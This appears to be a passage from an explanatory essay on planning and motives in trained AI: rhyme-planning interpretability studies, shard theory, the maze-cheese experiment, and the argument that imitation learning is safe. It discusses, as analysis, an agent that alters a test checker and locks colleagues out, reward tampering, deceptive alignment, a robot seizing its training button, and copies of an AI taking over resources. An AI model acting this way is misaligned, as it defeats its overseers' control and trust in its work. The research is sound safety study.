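Rhyming verse is useful for studying planning in language models because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's next line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". Components that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, the line tended to end in "habit", and the earlier words changed to fit, so that the hunger became "a powerful habit". When they inserted an unrelated planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found components for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

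Haiku represents a future word and writes towards it. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates, which resembles having several options, but nobody showed that the model worked out the line each word would lead to and compared the results. Haiku is also a finished commercial product, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it learned to do this from human text or in later training.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base models and models further trained to follow instructions. They calculated the average difference in activations between, for example, lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", and added it at the end of a poem's first line. This changed the rhyme, and often the words leading up to it. After a line ending in "brick", one model's preferred continuation changed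 from a house "enduring every trick" to one "enduring sun and rain". To check whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. In every model, words with the intended rhyme came up more often than chance would explain. The effects were generally stronger in the instruction-trained models, but base models showed them too, so learning to predict human text is evidently enough to produce some anticipation.

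However, a model can anticipate a rhyme without choosing a word in advance. Changing the activations effectively redirected most of these models only at the last word of the first line, which already determines the rhyme. A change there is rather like giving the model a different first line, so it would also affect a model that looked back for the rhyme only when one was due. Changing the activations at the line break is a better test of planning, because the model has to have added any plan stored there.

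Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break. When they patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, though, only Gemma-3-27B changed its ending to match, in up to 63% of completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded. They carried the information at the line break but did not use it there, and relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model. (The main result comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 completions each.)

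Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation in the Qwen models and found that even the 14-billion-parameter version usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, components that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the rhyming sound is stored. This is a heuristic because the model never works out how each possible line would end.

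Hanna and Ameisen also found less preparation in the middle of the line than Maar and colleagues did, which may be partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide any contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the middle words could indicate the rhyme.

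Hanna and Ameisen did find planning on simpler tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The smallest Qwen models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Components for "accountant" were already active in the larger model before it wrote the article. Switching such components off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors.

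However, the circuit that handles articles is different from the one that handles rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have learned to plan one common task at a time, with no general mechanism behind it. The planning itself therefore looks much like a collection of learned routines. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits this picture. It probed models as they wrote out chains of thought and found that they planned only a short way ahead, mostly moving from one step to the next without a precise overall plan.

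Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining encourages so little planning. During pretraining, the network always continues text that a person has already written. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still starts from the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, the model continues its own text, including its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. If this hypothesis is right, planning should become more common as developers do more training on outcomes.

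### Whether local rules can add up to a search

A network that consists of many simple local rules could still be searching, because ordinary search procedures also consist of simple local rules. For example, someone can explore a branching cave by always taking a passage she hasn't tried and, if there is none, going back to the last junction. Each decision concerns only one junction and involves no prediction of where a passage leads. Repeated often enough, the procedure takes her through the whole cave, so she will find the exit if there is one.

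*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies almost exactly this situation mathematically. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) moves through a hidden tree and observes only its immediate surroundings and history. To succeed, it has to learn when to explore, how to avoid repeating itself and when to go back. The search takes place over a series of actions rather than within one forward pass, and each action can come from a simple rule.

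The chess network Leela combines simple rules to look ahead within a single pass. One of its heads links each square to those a knight's move away, a rule no more complicated than that of an arithmetic neuron that fires when a number is even. The two networks differ in how their rules connect. In arithmetic, the rules all contribute to the same total, and Nikankin and colleagues found that their unordered combination explains most of the model's accuracy. In Leela, some heads process information about a future move, and another head carries the result back to the present decision. Listing the pattern each neuron responds to would not reveal this difference. To rule out search, researchers have to trace how the network uses each rule's output. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic, but nobody has done it for a language model's behaviour in general.

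*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how much planning a model can do in a single pass. Models were given a list of connections that form several equally long branches from one starting point, and a target at the end of one branch. They had to name the first step towards the target. Suppose the branches are S–A–B–C, S–D–E–F and S–G–H–I, and the target is F. The connections at S don't show which branch leads to F, but one can work backwards. E leads to F and D leads to E, so the answer is D. The same simple rule, "find what leads to this point", works for branches of any length, if the network can apply it enough times.

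In most cases, language models can't learn to plan many steps internally when they are trained only on correct final answers, with no help on the steps in between. Xu and colleagues found that a tiny transformer trained this way learned to solve problems up to three steps deep, while GPT-4o, a vastly larger model from OpenAI, reached only five. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Seven is a lower bound for GPT-5.4, because the researchers couldn't train it on the task. These depths are also based on a low standard, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing.

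The hard part seems to be discovering the procedure. Models trained on problems of depth six, seven or eight never did better than chance, but models trained on depth five solved some problems of depth eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mix of short and long problems. Training a model on gradually longer tasks might therefore produce much deeper hidden planning than appeared in these experiments.

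"Mostly heuristics" fairly describes a single forward pass in the language models whose internals researchers have studied so far. Researchers have found no language model that predicts the results of several plans within one pass and picks the one with the best score, and the planning they have found covers only a word or a short phrase. This would make it hard for a model to devise an elaborate scheme, such as faking a test result and locking out colleagues, without showing signs of it in the text it writes. But an agent can plan over many passes by writing out intermediate steps. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out its backward steps, it solved problems of depth 20 after just 20 training updates.

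## What does shard theory say about how heuristics become values and plans?

An agent that writes out its steps can plan much further ahead than a single forward pass allows, but this ability doesn't determine what the agent plans for or which plans it considers. Shard theory tries to explain both with heuristics. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, presented it in a series of posts in 2022. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and how people learn within a lifetime.

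### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar sets off a built-in reward signal in her brain, and learning then strengthens the computations that led to the reward. If she grabbed a juice pouch shortly before tasting the sugar, she ends up with something like the rule "if a pouch is within reach, grab it". The rule does nothing when no pouch is around, because learning strengthened it only in situations with a pouch.

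Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what she will see and feel next, and so gradually builds a model of the world. She can now represent a pouch that is behind her back. Turning round leads to juice, so learning strengthens that behaviour too. Eventually she has a cluster of such rules, which Pope and Turner call a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, strengthened by past reward and active in certain contexts. Turner thinks a value is just this kind of influence. If a student values doing well at school, something in her decision-making favours actions and plans that lead to learning and good grades, in a range of contexts.

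Several shards can be active at once. Suppose the child sees a juice pouch on the table, but her mother has told her to leave it alone. The juice shard makes plans that end in drinking more likely, while another shard, formed by her mother's past approval, makes them less likely. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding, which is a metaphor. The juice shard only has to push decisions in a direction that would have led to juice before, and it doesn't have to be an agent that wants juice.

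Planning is another learned skill. A child who thinks of moving a chair to the fridge gets more juice than one who only grabs for it, so reward strengthens that kind of thinking as well. Whichever shards are active then set the goal of the planning and influence which plans come to mind.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner concluded from this picture that agents trained by reinforcement learning will usually not care much about reward. His July 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

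His argument rests on what reward does in a training algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network takes an action a in a situation s, and the algorithm changes the network's weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The reward, R, sets the size of the change. The formula does not require the network to represent R or to prefer a larger one.

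Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The rules active in the robot at those moments are about trash ("if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it"), and the training makes the robot follow them more often. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, it still has no motive to seize the button, because it has never acted for the sake of button presses. If anything, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since it would collect less trash if it took up pressing the button.

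(Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that come before it. He later corrected this, since it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions likelier in certain kinds of situations. The opening step of the juice story deserves the same caution.)

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main aim in life. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions, such as trying every action at least once, fail in the real world, where an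 agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

The argument covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning a model of what the actions lead to. It doesn't cover AlphaZero, whose search picks moves for their predicted results. Critics add that it doesn't cover people either, since they plan important decisions with a model of the world. The algorithms that developers use on language models are mostly the kind Turner had in mind, but a language model begins reinforcement learning in a very different state from the robot. It has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, so it may start with thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

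Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed pretrained models. He has since dropped his argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late in training to become an agent's main motive, and he now considers reward optimization more likely. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

But even if Turner is right, the software company's test suite is still at risk, because training can reinforce changing the checker whether or not the agent values reward. Turner distinguishes reward optimization, which means pursuing the reward signal itself, from specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to earn it. He agrees that language models often game specifications, which is enough to produce an extreme strategy.

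A footnote in the same essay reports Pope's view that the robot probably would try to control the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values in ways it did not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the button's owner would lose control of it either way.

### Planning without maximizing an evaluation

The classic worry about extreme strategies assumes that some part of the agent tries hard to maximize an objective. In one such design, a planner proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Turner thinks this design is doomed because, among a vast number of possible plans, the highest-scoring one is likely to exploit the grader's mistakes, for instance by manipulating a simulated person whose job is to judge it.

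In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent's shards direct its search for plans, rather than the agent searching for whatever would activate its shards most strongly. Someone who values learning looks for a good book or a good teacher, not for the experience that would best trick her into feeling that she had learned something. If she saw such an experience coming, she would avoid it because it would get in the way of learning. Her values therefore only have to lead to sensible judgments of the plans she actually thinks of, not of every conceivable plan.

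Turner extends this to people who know their own faults. He imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, his other values will lead him to stay away and try to fix the problem.

Some invented numbers show how shards could keep the software agent honest. Suppose one shard favours passing tests and another favours leaving colleagues' work alone. Each adds to or subtracts from a plan's total, and the agent picks a plan with a chance proportional to e raised to that total. (This formula is only one way to make the bidding metaphor precise.)

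| Plan | Bid for passing tests | Bid for colleagues' work | Total | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug honestly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 95.0% |
| Change the checker | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 4.7% |
| Change it and lock colleagues out | 2.1 | −6.0 | −3.9 | 0.3% |

The third plan gets the highest bid for passing tests, but the agent chooses it only about once in 400 attempts. If the second shard were a third as active, perhaps because the task description doesn't mention colleagues, the chances of choosing the three plans would become 50%, 36% and 14%. An agent built this way could behave well in a thousand ordinary tasks but still behave badly when a task's wording leaves out a cue.

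Critics doubt that getting rid of the grader makes as much difference as Turner believes. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns and averaged the results would also survive a few mistakes. An agent whose values are far enough from ours might still compete with us for resources, even if it never tried to fool itself. Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that an agent will hunt for loopholes in its own values, but much less reason to think that those values will include colleagues' control over their own code.

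### A maze, some cheese and a corner

The most detailed experiment on shard theory used a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, with a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner. In later tests with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

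Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, wanted to know what decided whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept those with a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, leaving out any with cheese in the training region. That left 5,239 runs. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time, which cut the errors by more than a third and suggests that the network was not choosing at random.

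The mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was far away in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the network just preferred to get reward sooner, only the number of steps should matter. Nearby cheese is also no easier to detect, because the network sees the whole maze at once. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's earlier write-up, Turner proposed this test before the project began because shard theory predicts that nearby cheese should activate a cheese-seeking influence more strongly.

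The team then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of them had high values where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of those eleven channels with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

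They could also steer the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 often sent it towards the matching spot in the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked best for spots near the route to the top-right corner. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the mouse's probabilities of making each correct move on the direct path to a target. Over all targets in 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking machinery they had not found.

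In another test, they recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations at the start of a maze, and then subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. It mostly ignored the cheese. A similar procedure with a corner that reached higher up gave them a "top-right vector", and adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. They could do both at once without either effect spoiling the other. (Adding the cheese vector, oddly, did nothing.)

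This is good evidence that one network can have several goals whose strength depends on context, and against the idea that training simply picks out a goal that earns the most reward. The network learned an attraction to the corner, even though reaching the corner region earned nothing during training unless the mouse also found the cheese there. In the earlier write-up, however, the team cautions against too neat an account. They first thought the network had a cheese goal and a corner goal, and dismissed odd cases as exceptions, but later decided that its goals were richer than that.

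It is less clear whether the eleven channels are part of a motive. They may just encode where the cheese is, in which case changing them is like giving the mouse false information about the cheese's location. The team replies that different channels seem to start slightly different cheese-seeking computations, so beliefs and motives are hard to tell apart in a network like this one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about capable planners. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it cannot think about its own goals. A critic asked whether the results would hold for an agent trained on the same task with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The reply was only a prediction that such an agent would learn more quickly to get the cheese every time during training. If the agent were also less drawn to the corner in the later tests, the case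 for shards in stronger systems would be weaker.

### Whether shards merge into one goal

Thane Ruthenis, a critic of shard theory, argues that general-purpose search merges an agent's heuristics into one goal. This is plausible because heuristics are useful only in situations like those that produced them, and a capable agent constantly meets new ones. When the software agent faces a tool that no rule covers, it can work out what goal its rules served and plan directly for that goal. The more often it does so, the more it relies on the inferred goal and the less the original rules matter. Eventually the agent may pursue that goal even in ways the original rules would have prevented.

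Shard theorists can answer that a planner doesn't come with a goal of its own. If the agent's shards determine what the planner works on, they also influence any attempt to summarise them, and a shard that favours colleagues' interests would weigh against a summary that left those interests out. People are some evidence for this, since they plan far better than other animals and most of them still care about various things that they have never reduced to one formula.

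Merging shards into a single goal need not be a disaster. A goal that gave proper weight to everything the shards had protected could lead to the same honest debugging. The danger is that the goal will omit a concern. While many partial influences guide the agent, one may cover a concern that another misses. Once a strong search works from one explicit goal, an omitted concern becomes one of Russell's unconstrained features. The dispute therefore matters most for agents that search hard and can rewrite their own priorities, and there is little direct evidence about such agents.

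Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised a related problem, reflective stability, which is whether an agent's values survive its own thinking about them. An agent that switches off two tests every midnight, when one shard is active, and restores them every morning, when another is active, wastes effort by the standards of both shards. A capable agent would notice the conflict and settle it, but shard theory does not guarantee that it would do so in favor of the more human-like shard.

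Turner's man with the holiday home is a partial reply, since his better values shape his choices first and lead him to protect them. But that protection depends on which shards are strong when the agent becomes able to reflect. The same mechanism worried Pope. An agent that protects its values from bad influences may also block its developers from correcting them, which would clearly override other people's control.

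### A theory of people and a forecast about AI

*Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, describes a research programme that makes predictions about both people and trained models. The theory could be wrong about brains but still useful for machines, or the reverse.

People's behaviour depends on context. In experiments, ordinary people have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and shard theory attributes this to habits of deference strengthened by similar situations in the past. Neuroscience also provides some support for the theory. In lampreys, separate brain regions specialise in behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. This looks a lot like bidding, though it doesn't show that the lamprey learned its "bids" from reward.

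In Steven Byrnes's different model of the brain, a learning part produces thoughts, other circuits that he calls thought assessors score them, and a steering part supplies innate drives. If he is right, brains do contain something like a grader, and Turner's contrast between graders and shards is too sharp. Turner can accept that the brain scores thoughts and still deny that people aim at high scores. For example, a woman's brain may give a high score to the thought of visiting her sister, but her goal is to see her sister rather than to produce the score.

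Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that human values are partly heritable, whereas shard theory explains them largely through learning. Pope and Turner had argued that genes cannot directly specify a fear of death, for example, because the place in the brain where a particular person's concept of death will form is not fixed in advance. Turner responds to Miller by comparing values with mathematical ability, which is also heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how they are first connected. This makes heritability compatible with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute with twin studies.

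This objection matters for the forecast even though language models have no genes. If people are decent partly because of inborn drives, then rewarding a language model for passing tests will not recreate the process that made people decent. Any decency in the model would have to come from the human text it learned to predict or from what developers chose to reward.

Another reason pretraining fits the theory awkwardly is that a shard, by definition, gets its strength from past reward, and a base model has never received any. Turner thinks a similar lesson applies, because the pretraining loss also changes the network little by little without becoming its goal. But predicting text teaches a model how thousands of different people would behave, including careless and malicious ones. Which of these patterns affects an agent's decisions depends on the prompt and on later training. Pope later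 made a broader case for optimism about trained AI, but the juice story alone doesn't show that the careful engineer's habits will prevail.

Tests on language models so far bear more on Turner's claim about reward than on shards themselves. Researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in his favour, though he admits that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model acted as it did. The phrase "to get higher reward" in a model's output, for example, may only mean "to do well". He has therefore said that his prediction fails if ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and that prefers reward without task completion more than 70%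 of the time across varied tasks.

A closer counterpart to the maze experiment would vary something that doesn't affect the result. Researchers could give an agent the same failing test suite many times, with the checker's code sometimes already open and sometimes one simple command away. An agent that computed the consequences of each plan would change the checker about equally often in both conditions. Shard theory predicts that the agent would change it more often when the code was already open.

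## Would an AI trained only to imitate people avoid extreme strategies?

Shard theory is about agents that learn from reward. Developers could instead train a system only to predict what people do, then let it act on its predictions. This kind of imitative learning does not reward plans for working. If the system locks colleagues out of their code, it does so because it predicts, rightly or wrongly, that a person would.

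Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction.

### The core argument

No person has ever controlled all of humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human being, and an observer could easily tell it apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so stronger optimisation should make this outcome less likely, whereas in the classic worry about extreme strategies it makes the outcome more likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe from an imitator has to give a plausible account of every step leading to it.

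The same reasoning applies to extreme strategies that come nowhere near causing extinction. If engineers almost never lock out their colleagues to get a test suite to pass, an AI that imitates them well should almost never do it either.

Training an AI to imitate people penalizes rare mistakes only slightly, so the AI may still occasionally choose a plan that people never would. Suppose engineers never choose a particular extreme plan, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. This raises the imitator's average loss on such decisions by only −ln(0.9999), or about 0.0001. A tester would have to watch about 10,000 decisions to see the plan once. One such mistake can also put the imitator in a situation unlike any in its training data, where its next predictions may be worse.

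In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied a more cautious imitator, which can ask the person what to do, though it needs to ask less and less often. They proved an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely if the person had acted the whole time. An ordinary language model can't ask a person what to do before it writes the next word.

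### Could part of an imitator take over the whole?

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of its behaviour. They trace two of them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The Attention Director Argument, from 2008, starts from the fact that predicting well requires deciding what to concentrate on. To predict what an engineer will type next, for example, an imitator may have to choose between the latest error message and the comments in the code. The part that chooses has the goal of predicting accurately. According to the argument, most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this part will recognise that and try to take control.

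Cohen and Hutter reply that this is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is finished almost immediately. Their main objection concerns what information the attention director would have about the effects of its choices. They describe two models it could use.

In Model N, attending to the error message changes the rest of the current computation, making its prediction better or worse, and nothing after that matters. In Model M, the same choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and could affect the outside world through it. Both models fit the director's experience so far, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished. (A calculation could in principle disturb the hardware and so affect the outside world, but engineers work hard to prevent this.) Model N is much simpler, so a learner that prefers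 simple explanations will use it. A director using Model N has no reason to seize a data centre, because in that model its choices can't affect one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than the detailed understanding of Earth that the imitator already needs to predict people, even though Earth includes the computer that runs the imitator. An account of Earth includes only the choices the director actually makes. To compare options, the director must also work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make. Model M therefore needs a rule beyond the laws of physics that finds the right computer in the modelled world and replaces its state with each option in turn.

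This is a good reply if the director's goal ends with each prediction, and training on prediction alone gives little reason for a longer-term goal to form. The appeal to simplicity is less certain. Nobody has measured how much more complex Model M would be for a network that has already learned a lot about computers, or how strongly training favours the simpler model.

In his Rational Subroutine Argument (2023), Yudkowsky claims that a system that imitates people who work out how to achieve their ends must contain a subroutine that can do such reasoning. He argues that this subroutine will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and so it will do that.

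Cohen and Hutter first reply that people reason fairly well but slightly lazily about how to reach their goals, without considering every resource in the universe. An imitator needs only this kind of reasoning to predict people. They also reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the subroutine receives the goal of manufacturing computers, along with a list of possible keystrokes and their effects on email and a bank account. It returns a sequence of keystrokes without sending an email or paying a supplier. Finishing the calculation would carry out the plan only if the available actions were changes to the memory locations where the subroutine writes its answer. Imitating a person doesn't require giving the subroutine a problem of that kind.

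The second reply is much weaker for an agent, because its scaffold carries out what the model writes. If the imitator predicts that an engineer would type a certain command, the scaffold runs it. Safety then depends on the first reply, that the engineer might have made the same plan herself.

The other four counterarguments are as follows:

- In the Cartesian Demon Argument, from Paul Christiano, a predictor suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and so reproduces the errors they would insert to gain influence over our world, to which Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation of the same data leaves out the beings.
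- In the Simplicity of Optimality Argument, from David Krueger, an imitator learns to pursue a goal optimally because that is a simpler idea than pursuing it as a person would, to which they reply that no human action in the data looks like taking over the world to be on the safe side.
- In the Character Destiny Argument, from Gwern Branwen, an imitator comes to treat its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story, to which they reply that a human author could not write a plan for world domination that works.
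- In the Deceptive Alignment Argument, which they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, a part with its own goal imitates people well during training so that it can act on that goal later, to which they reply that it would have little reason to form the necessary beliefs and that training would probably wear it away.

### Unwilling or unable?

In their core argument, Cohen and Hutter treat history as evidence of what people choose, but history also depends on what people were able to do. When Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has had the means. He wrote that we have "zero data" on what a person would do with that much power. He agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubts they will become that powerful.

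Grilo replied that most people's desire for resources levels off. Someone who receives $10 million will probably invest it rather than take great risks to reach $10 trillion. People also tend to acquire power gradually, and a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that this gradualness, too, reflects people's limited ability. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it.

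There is plenty of data on the scale of nations, and much of it supports Barnett. Napoleon seized power in France in 1799 and conquered much of Europe before other countries' armies stopped him. Many less famous officers have also overthrown their governments. An AI that faithfully imitated people in their position would sometimes attempt a coup, just as one that faithfully imitated engineers would sometimes switch off an inconvenient test.

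Geoffrey Miller, the critic of shard theory, also argued in the same discussion that some extremists want most or all people dead, and that an AI imitating them would be dangerous. Grilo doubts that such groups will be able to train the leading models, and expects those models to imitate the majority. But a base model learns from extremists' writing too, whether or not its developers want it to imitate them.

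### Predicting people without being like them

Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced imitator will imitate people well. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that even a network that imitates people well may be very unlike them internally, because predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, say, 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A network that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it, which quickly becomes infeasible as the numbers grow. Scientists also learn their results by running an experiment, while a network has to predict them from the earlier sections of the paper. Even human errors can be hard to predict, and an actress who knows exactly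 which mistakes someone will make can perform them without being as error-prone herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if networks ended up thinking like people, since their task is different and harder. Readers of the post accepted that prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but several thought he had claimed too much. We can't infer from a task's demands how well a particular system will do it, or how. For example, one can always calculate another digit of pi, but this doesn't make every calculator superhuman at everything.

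Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding numbers is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view about mechanism. But Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks the comparison with an actress is misleading about motive, because a person who predicts what someone will say can then decide what to do about it based on what she wants, while a base model just writes what it predicts.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes can both be right. A network may need more than human ability to predict what an engineer will write, but if it correctly predicts a clumsy repair, it will produce that repair. Its greater ability would become dangerous if some part of the network used many predictions to pursue its own goal. Prediction alone gives no strong reason to expect that, though Byrnes also warns against assuming that a trained model behaves just like a person.

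A related disagreement is about how capable an imitator can become. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would exceed the abilities of the people imitated. This is plausible for a system that learns from one person's actions as she takes them, but text often doesn't show the work that went into it. People may spend days revising an essay, and a network that learns to write such essays without revising can do something that the people who wrote them could not.

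### Human text and human conduct

*Foom & Doom 2* notes that training data includes fiction and data dumps, so it differs systematically from human behaviour. Poisoners and usurpers are far more common in novels than in real life. News reports cover the employee who wrecked a company's servers, but not the thousands who did no damage. They rarely mention an engineer who debugs until midnight and leaves a note about the remaining failures.

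The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, calls models trained on prediction "simulators" because they can continue text in ways that match the patterns of their training data. A simulator's output therefore depends heavily on the kind of text it appears to be continuing.

As an invented example, suppose one real engineer in 100,000 would lock her colleagues out, but 30% of fictional engineers would, because stories need dramatic events. If the situation gives a model reason to think there is a 2% chance that it is in a story, a model that imitates text perfectly will lock colleagues out in about 0.6% of attempts, which is 600 times the rate among real engineers. More training on the same text would not lower this rate, because the model's predictions are already correct.

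Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen is much less helpful here. A novelist who can't write a working plan for world domination can still easily describe someone changing a test file and a few passwords. If an agent writes the commands for those changes and its scaffold runs them, they work whether or not a story suggested them.

Byrnes points out that human text also contains reassuring patterns, since people who behave nicely in it do not usually turn into ruthless schemers when circumstances change. He thinks pretrained models mostly learn this too, but cautions that a model may not extend what it has learned as a person would. His examples include the death threats made by Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions.

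### Ten thousand copies of one engineer

Even a perfect imitation of one careful engineer could soon be in a position no engineer has been in. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the computers that developers use to train a system can run many instances of it in parallel. If 10,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as the engineer, they would do about 270 years of her work every day.

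Suppose she would do something drastic on one difficult evening in 10,000. She will probably never do it in her career. If 10,000 copies each face such an evening and choose independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

It may be too optimistic to assume that copies of an AI system would make their choices independently. An officer planning a coup needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn the government, whereas copies of one system might all find the same plan acceptable. They could also cause great harm without any one copy making an unusual choice. For example, each might rent a little more computing power for its project, as any engineer would, until together they had taken most of what was available.

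No engineer has ever been one of 10,000 fast copies, so an AI in that situation has no human behaviour to match, and it is hard to say what faithful imitation would mean. The AI has to extrapolate, and it can do so badly even if it fits all of its training data.

### Which systems the argument covers

Much of Cohen and Hutter's conclusion still holds despite these objections, because a model would have to extrapolate strangely from ordinary human behaviour to arrive at killing everyone. Their argument is weaker for the less extreme strategies that people write about, sometimes attempt, or could carry out if they had many copies of themselves.

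It also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of such planners and treat imitators more leniently.

No assistant deployed in 2026 is a pure imitator. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive base model. They use a theorem to question whether this arrangement is safe. The real system closest to the one Cohen and Hutter defend is the base model, before its developers have rewarded it for pleasing a user or passing a test.

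## Why do some researchers expect trained assistants to keep human-like motives?

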